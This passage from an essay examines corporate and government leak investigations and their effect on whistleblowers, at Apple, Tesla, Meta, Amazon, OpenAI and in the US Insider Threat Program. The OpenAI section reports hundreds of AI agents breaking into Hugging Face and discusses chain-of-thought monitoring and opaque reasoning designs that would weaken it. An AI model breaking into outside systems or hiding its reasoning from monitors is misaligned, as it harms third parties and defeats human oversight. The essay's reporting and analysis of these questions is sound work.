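In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple and was now OpenAI's hardware chief. Liu, an engineer, had left Apple for OpenAI that January. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) alleges that Liu kept a work laptop, discovered that a bug still let him into Apple's file storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI.

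Apple says its evidence came from its own devices and systems. It had server logs and messages from Liu that remained on the work laptop of a colleague still at Apple. In one message, he wrote "LOL" about his continued access. In another, he advised her on how to copy files and "avoid trouble with the security team".

OpenAI's defence is partly that Apple should not have read these messages. In its August motion to dismiss the case, OpenAI argues that Apple reviewed personal iMessages left on company devices after encouraging staff to use their personal iCloud accounts for work, according to Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026). iCloud syncs messages across every device where the account's owner signs in, so a message an employee types on her own phone can appear on a company laptop.

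OpenAI published Liu's exchange with another former colleague, who was copying work files from Liu's account, in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). Four days after leaving, Liu suggested signing out of iMessage on the laptop because messages about his new job might show up there. The colleague apologized and promised not to look at anything else. By late November Liu was suing Apple for invading his privacy. According to Soha's *OpenAI kiện ngược Apple, tố ép nhà cung cấp*, a Vietnamese news report, he claims that Apple kept reading his iMessages after he withdrew permission on January 26, which is the date in California when he made the suggestion to the colleague. But he had also written that the colleague could stay signed in to the account for files, and that iMessage "might get you in trouble", which is not a clear refusal.

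OpenAI and the two men filed counterclaims on November 27. They accuse Apple of using former employees' accounts to "monitor and ensnare departing employees", according to *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple called the filing an attempt to distract from its own case. It says the case is about deliberate theft, not information that people kept by accident (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*).

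The accusations of theft may still be true. Three days after the counterclaims, Apple asked to add new allegations, including that Tan had copied tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work email account to a personal computer. Apple now alleges that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). OpenAI alleges that an engineer who spent six months at OpenAI before returning to Apple sent himself more than 100 files about an unreleased device. Each company therefore says that insiders took its confidential information to benefit the other, which is roughly what supporters of close monitoring would predict. The trial is due in July 2027.

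Nobody in this case claims to have been reporting wrongdoing, but the method matters to whistleblowers. An employee who knows that her company logs its own systems might think it safe to write to a lawyer or a journalist from her own phone. If her personal account is also signed in on a work laptop, the company may already have a copy of the conversation, without hacking anything or asking to see her phone.

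OpenAI also says that about 400 people have joined it from Apple, and that Apple has sued two of them and sent warning letters to about 40 others. If so, Apple has sued or threatened roughly one in ten. The figures alone don't show whether Apple is trying to frighten staff or responding fairly selectively to real evidence.

### Tesla

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had caught a leaker in 2008 with a kind of canary trap. He said the company sent everyone what looked like the same email but varied whether one or two spaces followed each sentence. Musk did not say what had leaked.

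A second hunt from the same year is closer to the case of the engineer and her memo, because the employee plainly thought he was warning customers about a serious danger to their money. He wrote to the gossip site Valleywag that Tesla had only about $9 million in the bank, although it had taken deposits from many customers for cars it had not yet built. He said he had talked a close friend into putting down $60,000 and could no longer stand by. According to Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk, Musk pasted the published letter into a document, noted the file's size and searched the company's printer logs for a job of the same size. The employee apologized and resigned.

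Ten years later, Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, gave information to Business Insider. In June 2018 it reported, partly from that information, that the factory was wasting large amounts of raw material and that damaged batteries were going into cars. Tesla denied that the cars were unsafe. Musk told all staff that an employee had committed extensive sabotage, and Tesla sued Tripp for $167 million, alleging that he had hacked its manufacturing software and sent gigabytes of data to outsiders. Tripp said he was a whistleblower and took his claims to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors. He is almost certainly the former Tesla employee Max Alexander refers to in his argument for monitoring staff activity.

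Tesla said in its complaint that Tripp admitted to the copying after investigators confronted him with evidence. The company also passed the local sheriff a tip that Tripp was planning to attack the factory, but deputies found him unarmed and saw no credible threat. In 2019 a former security manager at the factory told Bloomberg Businessweek that Tesla's investigators had hacked Tripp's phone, which Tesla denied.

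In 2020 a judge rejected his claim that Tesla had defamed him, and he agreed to pay the company $400,000 and admitted breaking trade-secret law. The lawsuit established that he leaked, but not whether he reasonably believed the batteries were dangerous, which was the question of public interest.

Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla service technician in Norway, complained to managers about safety at work, and he says they turned against him. Tesla dismissed him in 2022. He had found that his account gave him access to a great deal of information unrelated to his job, and he passed about 100 gigabytes of it to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which published the "Tesla Files" in May 2023. The material included thousands of customer complaints about cars that braked or accelerated by themselves, and personal details of more than 75,000 people, most of them current or former employees.

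Tesla told those people that its investigation had identified two former employees as responsible, and that its lawsuits had led to the seizure of their devices. Krupski told the BBC that US road-safety regulators had interviewed him several times. Tesla needed to find out how it had lost its staff's personal records, and regulators ought to see complaints about braking.

### Meta

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (which renamed itself Meta in October 2021), expected the company to examine her activity on its systems. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed thousands of pages of internal research on her screen, which left no trace in the logs beyond any record of opening the documents. Shortly before her access ended, she typed a message into the search bar for investigators to find, saying that she loved the company and wanted to save it. She gave the material to the SEC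 and the Wall Street Journal, and the Journal used it to report that Facebook knew its products caused harm, including to teenage girls. In October she identified herself on television and testified to the Senate.

Facebook soon restricted some internal discussion groups about safety and elections that had been open to most staff, and told employees that leaks were the reason. Any company might do the same after losing so many documents, but the change also limited the kind of access to colleagues' work that had let Haugen gather her evidence.

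Meta's 2025 leak hunt began after Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained at a companywide meeting in January that "everything I say leaks", and a recording of the complaint leaked. Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, then sent a memo warning that Meta would take action against leakers, including dismissal. He added that Meta had recently parted with employees who had leaked information and taken sensitive documents. *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (Pringle, 2025) reports that someone gave the memo to The Verge.

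In February Meta confirmed that it had fired about 20 people for leaking after an investigation, and said it expected more dismissals. Its rule against leaking applies "no matter the intent", a spokesperson said in eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot*. Meta did not publish its methods or describe what each person had shared. The stories before the dismissals mostly concerned Zuckerberg's remarks to staff about TikTok, AI assistants, relations with the White House and an "intense" year ahead. PetaPixel's *Meta Fires 20 Employees for Leaking Private Meetings* quotes remarks, also leaked, that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technical officer, made at a meeting about people who hope a leak will pressure the company to change. "The opposite is more likely," he said.

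A rule that ignores intent is easy to apply and treats everyone alike, so it would also apply to a whistleblower like Haugen. The spokesperson's statement included no exception for reports of wrongdoing, although Meta's full policies may contain one, and the law would protect some disclosures regardless of Meta's rule.

### Amazon

Amazon did not need a leak investigation to identify Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, designers at its Seattle offices who had campaigned openly over its climate policy. In 2019 it had warned Costa that she could lose her job for speaking to the press without permission. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the two women publicly criticized conditions in Amazon's warehouses and offered to match donations to warehouse workers. Amazon fired both, saying they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Tim Bray, a vice-president, resigned in protest.

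The NLRB's staff concluded in 2021 that the dismissals were illegal. Amazon settled that September, agreeing to pay the two women's lost wages and post a notice telling employees about their rights. Their complaint, like Parrish's, concerned the right to speak up with colleagues about conditions at work. They got a settlement in about a year and a half, but Parrish's claims were still pending when the agency's leadership changed.

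In September 2020 Amazon advertised for intelligence analysts in its security department whose duties would include tracking "labor organizing threats" against the company. After an outcry, it withdrew the listings and said they had described the job inaccurately. That may be true, but whoever wrote them grouped union organizing with the other dangers security staff were to watch, though the listings aren't evidence that anyone did the work.

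### What leaked, and who became known

The table below sorts the cases by what people disclosed or were accused of disclosing. Some could go in two rows, such as the Apple meeting, which touched on whether the company paid people fairly.

| What came out | Cases | How the company identified the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product secrets | Apple's leakers of 2017–18 | Digital forensics and interviews | Dismissals, some arrests |
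| | Liu and Tan (disputed) | Server logs, messages on work laptops | Trial due in 2027 |
| Embarrassment | Apple's 2021 meeting | Parrish came under investigation; she denies leaking | Dismissal, labor claims withdrawn |
| | About 20 people at Meta | Meta hasn't said | Dismissal |
| Alleged wrongdoing or danger | Tesla's finances, 2008 | Printer logs | Resignation |
| | Tripp | Internal investigation and interviews | Paid Tesla $400,000 |
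| | Krupski | Internal investigation, after his dismissal | Lawsuit, seized devices |
| | Haugen | She named herself | Narrower access for other staff |
| | Gjøvik, Cunningham and Costa | They spoke openly | Dismissals, later settlements |

The bottom rows include two people whom Tesla identified from its own records and who thought, or said they thought, that they were exposing something serious. These cases show that repurposing happens at ordinary companies, at least in the sense that investigations meant for leakers catch people who see themselves as whistleblowers. They don't show that executives aimed the tools at people they knew to be honest. A later section covers HP, eBay and ByteDance, where executives had critics or reporters pursued.

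The table can't show how common each kind of case is, because different kinds become public in different ways. Companies that sue over stolen secrets make their evidence public. People who see themselves as whistleblowers often tell their own stories, so the bottom rows include many who wanted or at least accepted publicity. The table would not include an employee who leaked evidence of wrongdoing, quietly lost her job and signed a nondisclosure agreement, or one whom investigators never found.

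Apple's 29 leakers and Meta's 20 are the only totals here, and almost all of those 49 people are anonymous. If one in ten had been trying to expose something seriously wrong, about five would have been whistleblowers, and the public record of the two hunts would look the same as it does now.

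## OpenAI's dismissals over alleged leaks in 2024 and 2026

Hardly any of the people Apple and Meta dismissed in those investigations have publicly told their side. More is known about OpenAI, which has dismissed at least five researchers over alleged leaks, two in 2024 and three in 2026. Four have described what investigators asked them or what managers told them. All four worked on AI safety and say they had raised concerns inside the company.

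### Two dismissals in 2024

Early in 2024 OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to look for unusual activity by staff and protect the company from internal threats. Anyone who shares RAND's worries would think this a sensible hire. In April OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. No public evidence connects the post with the dismissals, and Izmailov has not given a detailed account of his dismissal.

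Aschenbrenner gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said his 2023 memo had described OpenAI's security as far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and methods. He showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, and after a serious security incident he sent it to some members of the board. He said the personnel department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

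Later, by his account, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AI, whether he was loyal to OpenAI, and what he had done when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. The company then searched his files and messages and found what it called a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him that it was firing him, rather than warning him, because of the security memo.

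OpenAI replied in 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

By his own account, Aschenbrenner sent a company document to outsiders, but he disputes that anything in it was secret and that it was the real reason for his dismissal. He describes investigators who started with a person and then found a disclosure, whereas leak investigations usually start with the disclosure. A search like that could implicate many researchers who had asked an outsider for comments. However, he is the only public source for that order of events, and he may not have known what prompted the lawyer's questions.

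### The argument over hidden reasoning

The 2026 dismissals followed a dispute about how AI models think. Since late 2024 OpenAI has built models that write out their working, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can read it to check what a model is doing. OpenAI's researchers did this after hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A model that did more of its thinking without writing it down might be more powerful, but people would have much less to read.

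Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve this kind of monitoring. Its co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI and three of its rivals. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 that companies should avoid the more opaque designs. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in a Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

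By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Korbak's work gave him a reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, to look into the Hugging Face attack, and had made Korbak its technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak told colleagues that METR might get too little access. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

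Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, according to the letter she later wrote with Korbak and Balesni (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). She also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### From a news story to three dismissals

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

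Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some others, and asked the first three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team said it suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three employees' Signal messages to him. The investigators found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

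It isn't public how the security team picked these employees, or whether it used the leak-finding version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had reportedly built.

The dismissals must have taken place between Monday, September 28 and Thursday, October 1. The Wall Street Journal reported them on October 1, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and OpenAI's statement on Friday, October 9 put them "last week". The Associated Press story, Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, opens with that statement, so a reader could mistake October 9 for the date of the dismissals. The phone inspections came about a week before the dismissals, some three weeks after The Information's story.

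### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI's first statement, reported by CBS News, did not name the three researchers or describe the information. It referred to a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data had handled company research. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety group.

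On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to outside experts under clear rules. They denied being The Information's source. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that board members and top executives had known about their outside contacts, and that they had kept to "the working norms of the time".

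OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the further breach was. It also said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, that it forgave good-faith mistakes, and that it agreed with the letter about monitoring.

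The three say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. The reasons below come from their accounts of what the company told them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with METR, and with a third party through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
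| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He removed secrets and had authorization to talk to Greenblatt | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with her having access |

Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work, and that she asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal. If OpenAI didn't mind her having access, it presumably objected to how she used it. "Repeatedly" and "by mistake" describe quite different behaviour, and the access log, which OpenAI has, would probably show which is closer to the truth.

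OpenAI's comments on METR are also hard to reconcile. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR. It told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint.

### What the denials leave open

Greenblatt told the Wall Street Journal that he did not leak any confidential information to The Information and that he never gives such information to reporters. METR has since hired him. His denial doesn't address what Korbak, Balesni and Wang told him. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, but not of talking to The Information.

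All of these statements could be true if OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what counts as confidential. Balesni thought he had removed the secrets from his proposal, but a security officer might think that an employee who argues urgently against a particular design has revealed that OpenAI is working on it.

OpenAI could also be sincere in saying that it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns, even if someone lost a job over one. Suppose an employee writes to an outside expert that the company's next model will be hard to monitor, and explains why. The message is both a warning and a description of the design. If the company fires her for the description, it can say that it does not object to warnings, but she could hardly have made the warning credible without describing the design. Under the definitions used here, her message would be a leak and probably whistleblowing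 as well.

### Why a sincere decision can look like a pretext

Balesni called the stated reason for his dismissal a pretext, and there is some support for his view. The three had spent months pressing leaders on a commercially important subject, and Korbak had argued with colleagues over how much METR should see. But the same facts could also fit a company that was honestly worried about protecting its designs. Anthropic, which had promised METR wide access to its systems, also told staff not to share model designs with METR's assessors because of the risk of leaks.

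OpenAI's vagueness doesn't show whether its reason was good. A company with a good reason might keep it private because explaining it would confirm a secret, expose the company to a lawsuit or embarrass a former employee, but a company with a bad reason would keep quiet too. OpenAI also had a further motive to say little after its experience in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which document had got him fired, and thezvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse.

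The three employees were all outspoken about safety, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, but they may not have been chosen for their opinions. If 3% of OpenAI's staff were outspoken about safety, a rough estimate of the share who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first evening, three employees picked at random would all be outspoken only about once in 37,000 tries. But if investigators suspected Greenblatt, as Balesni says, they may have looked for people who talked to him, and most people at OpenAI who talk to an outside safety researcher are probably safety researchers themselves.

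That should not reassure their colleagues much, because investigators who start from an outside safety expert will mainly question people who worry about safety, whether or not they intend to.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence unless one knows how common the setting is. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee leaked, and that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent employees with similar jobs also use them, finding them should raise his estimate only to 14%. If only 10% of innocent employees do, his estimate should rise to 50%. Korbak says the setting is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which would put the true figure closer to 14%. OpenAI had questioned other employees, so it could have checked how many of them used the setting.

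Deleted messages also can't clear anyone. If Korbak's chats with Greenblatt were entirely about METR's work, the full text would have helped him. An employee seeking advice from a lawyer or regulator has good reason to use an encrypted app on her own phone, because it keeps her questions out of her employer's logs, but she might now worry that using the app will count against her.

### What each side would have to show

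To support its account, OpenAI would need to show a rule that staff knew about, a particular piece of information that each person mishandled, and similar treatment of others who did the same. The last point matters because OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Good faith is a judgment call, and leaders may more readily see it in people who don't argue with them. A real breach and a wish to be rid of a critic could both have contributed to the dismissals.

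The researchers would need to show that they had permission for their outside contacts, or that OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from people who caused it less trouble. Evidence of what the decision-makers said to one another would be stronger, but the researchers are unlikely to have it.

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the three share secrets? | Slack messages, the proposal Balesni sent, any surviving Signal chats | OpenAI has the Slack messages; the researchers and Greenblatt may have the rest |
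| Had OpenAI allowed the contacts? | The authorization to speak with Greenblatt; Korbak's instructions for the METR work | OpenAI; perhaps the researchers |
| How did Wang use the executive's inbox? | The access log, her request to IT, her report of the mistake | OpenAI |
| Did others do the same and keep their jobs? | Records of earlier cases and of the other people questioned | OpenAI |
| Why did the leaders decide as they did? | The investigators' report and messages between leaders | OpenAI |
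| Who talked to The Information? | The reporters' own knowledge | The Information, and the source |

OpenAI probably holds most of the evidence, including evidence that might help the people it dismissed. Only OpenAI could settle much of the dispute on its own, by showing its file to an outside lawyer whom both sides trusted, without publishing any design. Its failure to do so counts slightly against it, though many employers would refuse simply to avoid setting a precedent.

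Aschenbrenner's case adds a little evidence, because in both years OpenAI fired safety researchers who had discussed their work with outsiders and believed they had removed anything sensitive. This could mean that the company uses leak rules against its critics, or equally that it enforces a strict rule that its safety researchers keep underestimating. OpenAI has not published records of other staff who discussed their work with outsiders, which would help show which explanation is right.

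### Since October

Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in the Fortune article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers wanted answers by November 13, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). No reply seems to have become public.

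Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the company had good reason to want more staff to speak up. Nobody has publicly said that either employee was among the three it dismissed.

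The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on November 16, although thezvi thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised.

They had also asked for clear rules on talking to outsiders. The agreement with Apollo Research, another of the four, contains one. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that the assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Employees now have a clear rule, but they also know that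 OpenAI will probably hear about their approach before they have explained it.

### Reports that colleagues are afraid

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. The three made a similar claim in their letter, and Wang wrote that anyone who spoke up or worked closely with outsiders could be next. These accounts come from people who had just lost their jobs and were disputing the reasons. They were well placed to hear from colleagues and may be reporting them accurately, but they were likely to hear most from those who sympathized with them. Nobody has published figures on how many people changed their behaviour.

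Thezvi observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while current OpenAI staff had not commented at all. Staff may have stayed silent because they were afraid, had been told not to discuss a personnel matter, or believed the company was right.

A little evidence points the other way. On October 2, the day after news of the dismissals broke, Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which was based on internal OpenAI Slack messages. Someone passed those messages on, though perhaps before hearing about the dismissals. One leak is weak evidence about several thousand employees, many of whom would never have contacted a reporter anyway. OpenAI could find out more by comparing how many safety concerns staff raised in the months before and after September, and by checking how many of its researchers were still talking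 to outside safety groups.

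## The US government's Insider Threat Program

OpenAI has published little about how it distinguishes whistleblowers from leakers, but the US government has had to put its rules in writing. Since 2011, its Insider Threat Program has used one system to deal with spies, violent employees and people who give secrets to the press. The program covers millions of federal workers and contractors, and it provides the longest public record of how such a system affects whistleblowers.

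The program began with a leak by Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. President Obama responded by signing Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011. Route Fifty's *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (2011) reports that the order's policies would apply to everyone who handles classified information, including contractors.

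The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains the order and the rules that followed. Every agency with access to classified networks had to appoint a senior official and set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. A task force led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had a year to write binding minimum standards for the whole executive branch.

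Under section 7(e) of the order, the new programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower law protects. This protection is weaker than it looks, because an agency that picks up a protected email while looking for something else could argue that it did not "seek" to detect it. Under section 7(i), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Whistleblower law does not protect an employee who gives classified documents to a journalist, no matter how serious the wrongdoing they reveal.

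The White House issued the standards in November 2012, along with a policy that defines the insider threat as intentional or unwitting harm to national security through espionage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure of national security information or loss of government resources. According to FAS's *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, the government released the policy only in June 2013, after reporters had obtained a copy.

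### What agencies must collect

The standards require agencies to gather information about each employee in one place. Security, personnel and network staff must give the insider-threat team regular access to their files, electronically if possible. The last column of this table is an inference about what the files could show.

| Source | Records the standards list | What they could show about a would-be whistleblower |
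|---|---|---|
| Security and counterintelligence | Polygraph reports, building access, travel, foreign contacts, financial disclosures | Late evenings in the office, money worries, a trip to meet a lawyer |
| Network security | Usernames and aliases, access levels, audit data, print logs, misuse of removable media | Which evidence she opened and printed |
| Personnel | Disciplinary and payroll files, requests to do outside work, personal contacts | An earlier quarrel with the managers she accuses |

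Agencies must also be able to monitor what people do on every classified network. Employees with clearances sign an agreement acknowledging that their activity on any agency network, classified or not, is subject to monitoring and could be used against them in criminal or disciplinary proceedings. Print logs later helped the FBI identify Reality Winner, a contractor whose case is discussed below.

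The program's standards require agencies to set up procedures for the insider-threat team to request especially sensitive information, including information held by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs to whom federal whistleblowers often report. Such a request could be proper if an inspector general were investigating a suspected spy. The standards do not require inspectors general to grant these requests, but they contain no explicit exception for the names of people who have complained.

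The standards require the senior official to consult lawyers and civil liberties staff, limit access to the records and follow whistleblower law. But the agency's head appoints the senior official and designates the people who review the programme, so most of these safeguards would depend on the head's subordinates even if the head had something to hide.

### Staff told to watch one another

The newspaper group McClatchy reported in *Obama’s Crackdown Views Leaks as Aiding Enemies of US* (June 2013) that the programme extended beyond the security agencies to the Peace Corps, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Education. Employees had to watch for "high-risk persons or behaviors" among their colleagues, and those who failed to report them could face penalties, including criminal charges.

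In a 2012 strategy, the Defense Department told managers to impress on staff that "leaking is tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". The Army ordered its personnel to report unauthorized disclosures even of unclassified information. In its training manual, the Department of Education warned that a trusted employee might become a threat because of stress, divorce, money problems or "frustrations with co-workers or the organization", though most people about to report wrongdoing are frustrated with their organization.

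Supporters had a reasonable case for the program. A senior Pentagon official told McClatchy that an employer who noticed an employee's debts or distress early could help before the employee turned to theft, violence or espionage. Colleagues also sometimes notice what security systems miss. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, failed polygraph tests but was not investigated, and the Navy caught him only after a co-worker saw him leave with classified documents.

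The warning signs are common, and nearly five million people had access to classified material in 2013. Very few of them can have been leakers or spies, so nearly everyone whom colleagues reported for debt, divorce or frustration would be innocent. *Obama's Continuing War Against Leakers* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a later McClatchy story in which experts and government documents indicated that nobody had scientifically proven that such profiling works.

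The programme also failed to stop the best-known leaks. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, took documents out on a thumb drive in 2013 despite strict limits on such devices. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guardsman who had posted secret documents in an online chat group to impress his friends. Air Force investigators concluded that some of his superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had failed to report it properly. These cases show that an agency can collect a lot of information about its staff without acting on the part that matters. The programme may still be useful, since nobody can count the leaks it prevented.

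A second Pentagon official, also anonymous, worried that managers would use profiles of "disgruntled employees" against honest people. Whistleblower laws deal with retaliation, he said, but "that doesn't mean you can't profile them before they're retaliated against." Ilana Greenstein, a former CIA officer, told McClatchy that this had in effect happened to her. After she complained through the agency's internal process about mismanagement in Baghdad, she said, security officials treated her as a threat and demanded her personal computers. The CIA declined to comment.

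### The FBI and its "registered" whistleblowers

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who helped write the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, asked the FBI for its insider-threat training materials. He wanted to see whether they explained the difference between a threat and a whistleblower. In April 2014 the head of the FBI's programme went to brief Grassley's staff and the staff of the Judiciary Committee's Democratic chairman, but did not bring the materials.

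In *Whistleblower Protections*, Grassley (2014) told the Senate that an FBI official had said there was no need to worry, because whistleblowers had to "register" and the programme would then know to avoid them. The FBI's representatives walked out after about ten minutes. Grassley said he had never heard of such a requirement and that confidentiality was sometimes a whistleblower's best protection. According to a 2014 newspaper story, *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*, an FBI spokesman later blamed a misunderstanding and denied any plan to register anyone.

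In written answers that eventually reached the Senate in July 2015, the FBI said it did not believe employees confused malicious insiders with colleagues who reported wrongdoing to authorized people (*Responses of the Federal Bureau of Investigation to Questions for the Record*, 2015). The only insider-threat course that all staff had to take came from the Defense Department, and Grassley complained that it didn't explain the distinction. The FBI taught whistleblower rights in a separate course every two years. Slides from an FBI (2014) training programme listed leaks, including those to the media, among the categories of threat.

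The FBI's confidence is harder to share because its own rules were complicated. At the time, its employees had legal protection only if they reported to one of nine senior officials or offices, so an agent who told her immediate supervisor had none. The FBI knew of four cases in which the Justice Department's adjudicators had made final findings of retaliation. It disciplined nobody, because the responsible employees had retired in two cases and it had decided through its internal process that no punishment was warranted in the others. Congress extended protection to reports made to supervisors in December 2016. Four months later, Grassley complained that the FBI still had not updated its policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on FBI to Comply with Whistleblower Protection Law* (2017).

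A register of whistleblowers was a clumsy answer to a real difficulty, though the idea sounded sinister. Investigators who want to leave whistleblowers alone must either know who they are or be unable to read what they write. With a register, investigators would know whom to leave alone, but they would also have a list of people who have complained. Having the monitoring software skip all messages to inspectors general, Congress or lawyers would be safer, but an employee's draft complaint and the files she opened to write it would still be exposed.

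### Safeguards added beside the programme

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19 in October 2012. It forbids retaliation against intelligence employees who report wrongdoing through authorized channels. It also forbids agencies to revoke anyone's security clearance as a reprisal, which matters because an intelligence officer without a clearance usually cannot work. Someone who loses an appeal inside the agency can ask three inspectors general to review the case, but they can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. Senator Grassley thought the directive weaker than the law he had proposed, and Congress passed stronger protections in 2014.

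The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act became law in November 2012. It covers most civilian federal employees but not those of the FBI or the intelligence agencies. It protects people who report wrongdoing as part of their normal duties, and it requires secrecy agreements to state that they do not override the right to report to Congress or an inspector general.

Only one of the new safeguards dealt directly with surveillance. In June 2012 the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives federal whistleblowers' disclosures and investigates retaliation, sent guidance to all agencies through the White House budget office, largely in response to events at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Office urged agencies to check that their monitoring did not interfere with confidential reports to it or to inspectors general, and warned against targeting such reports.

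### The FDA and its scientists

A group of scientists in the FDA's medical devices centre believed that managers were pressing them to approve unsafe devices, including some that exposed patients to too much radiation. They told Obama's transition team, Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. Details of devices under review also appeared in the press, and General Electric, which made some of them, complained that somebody had disclosed its confidential information.

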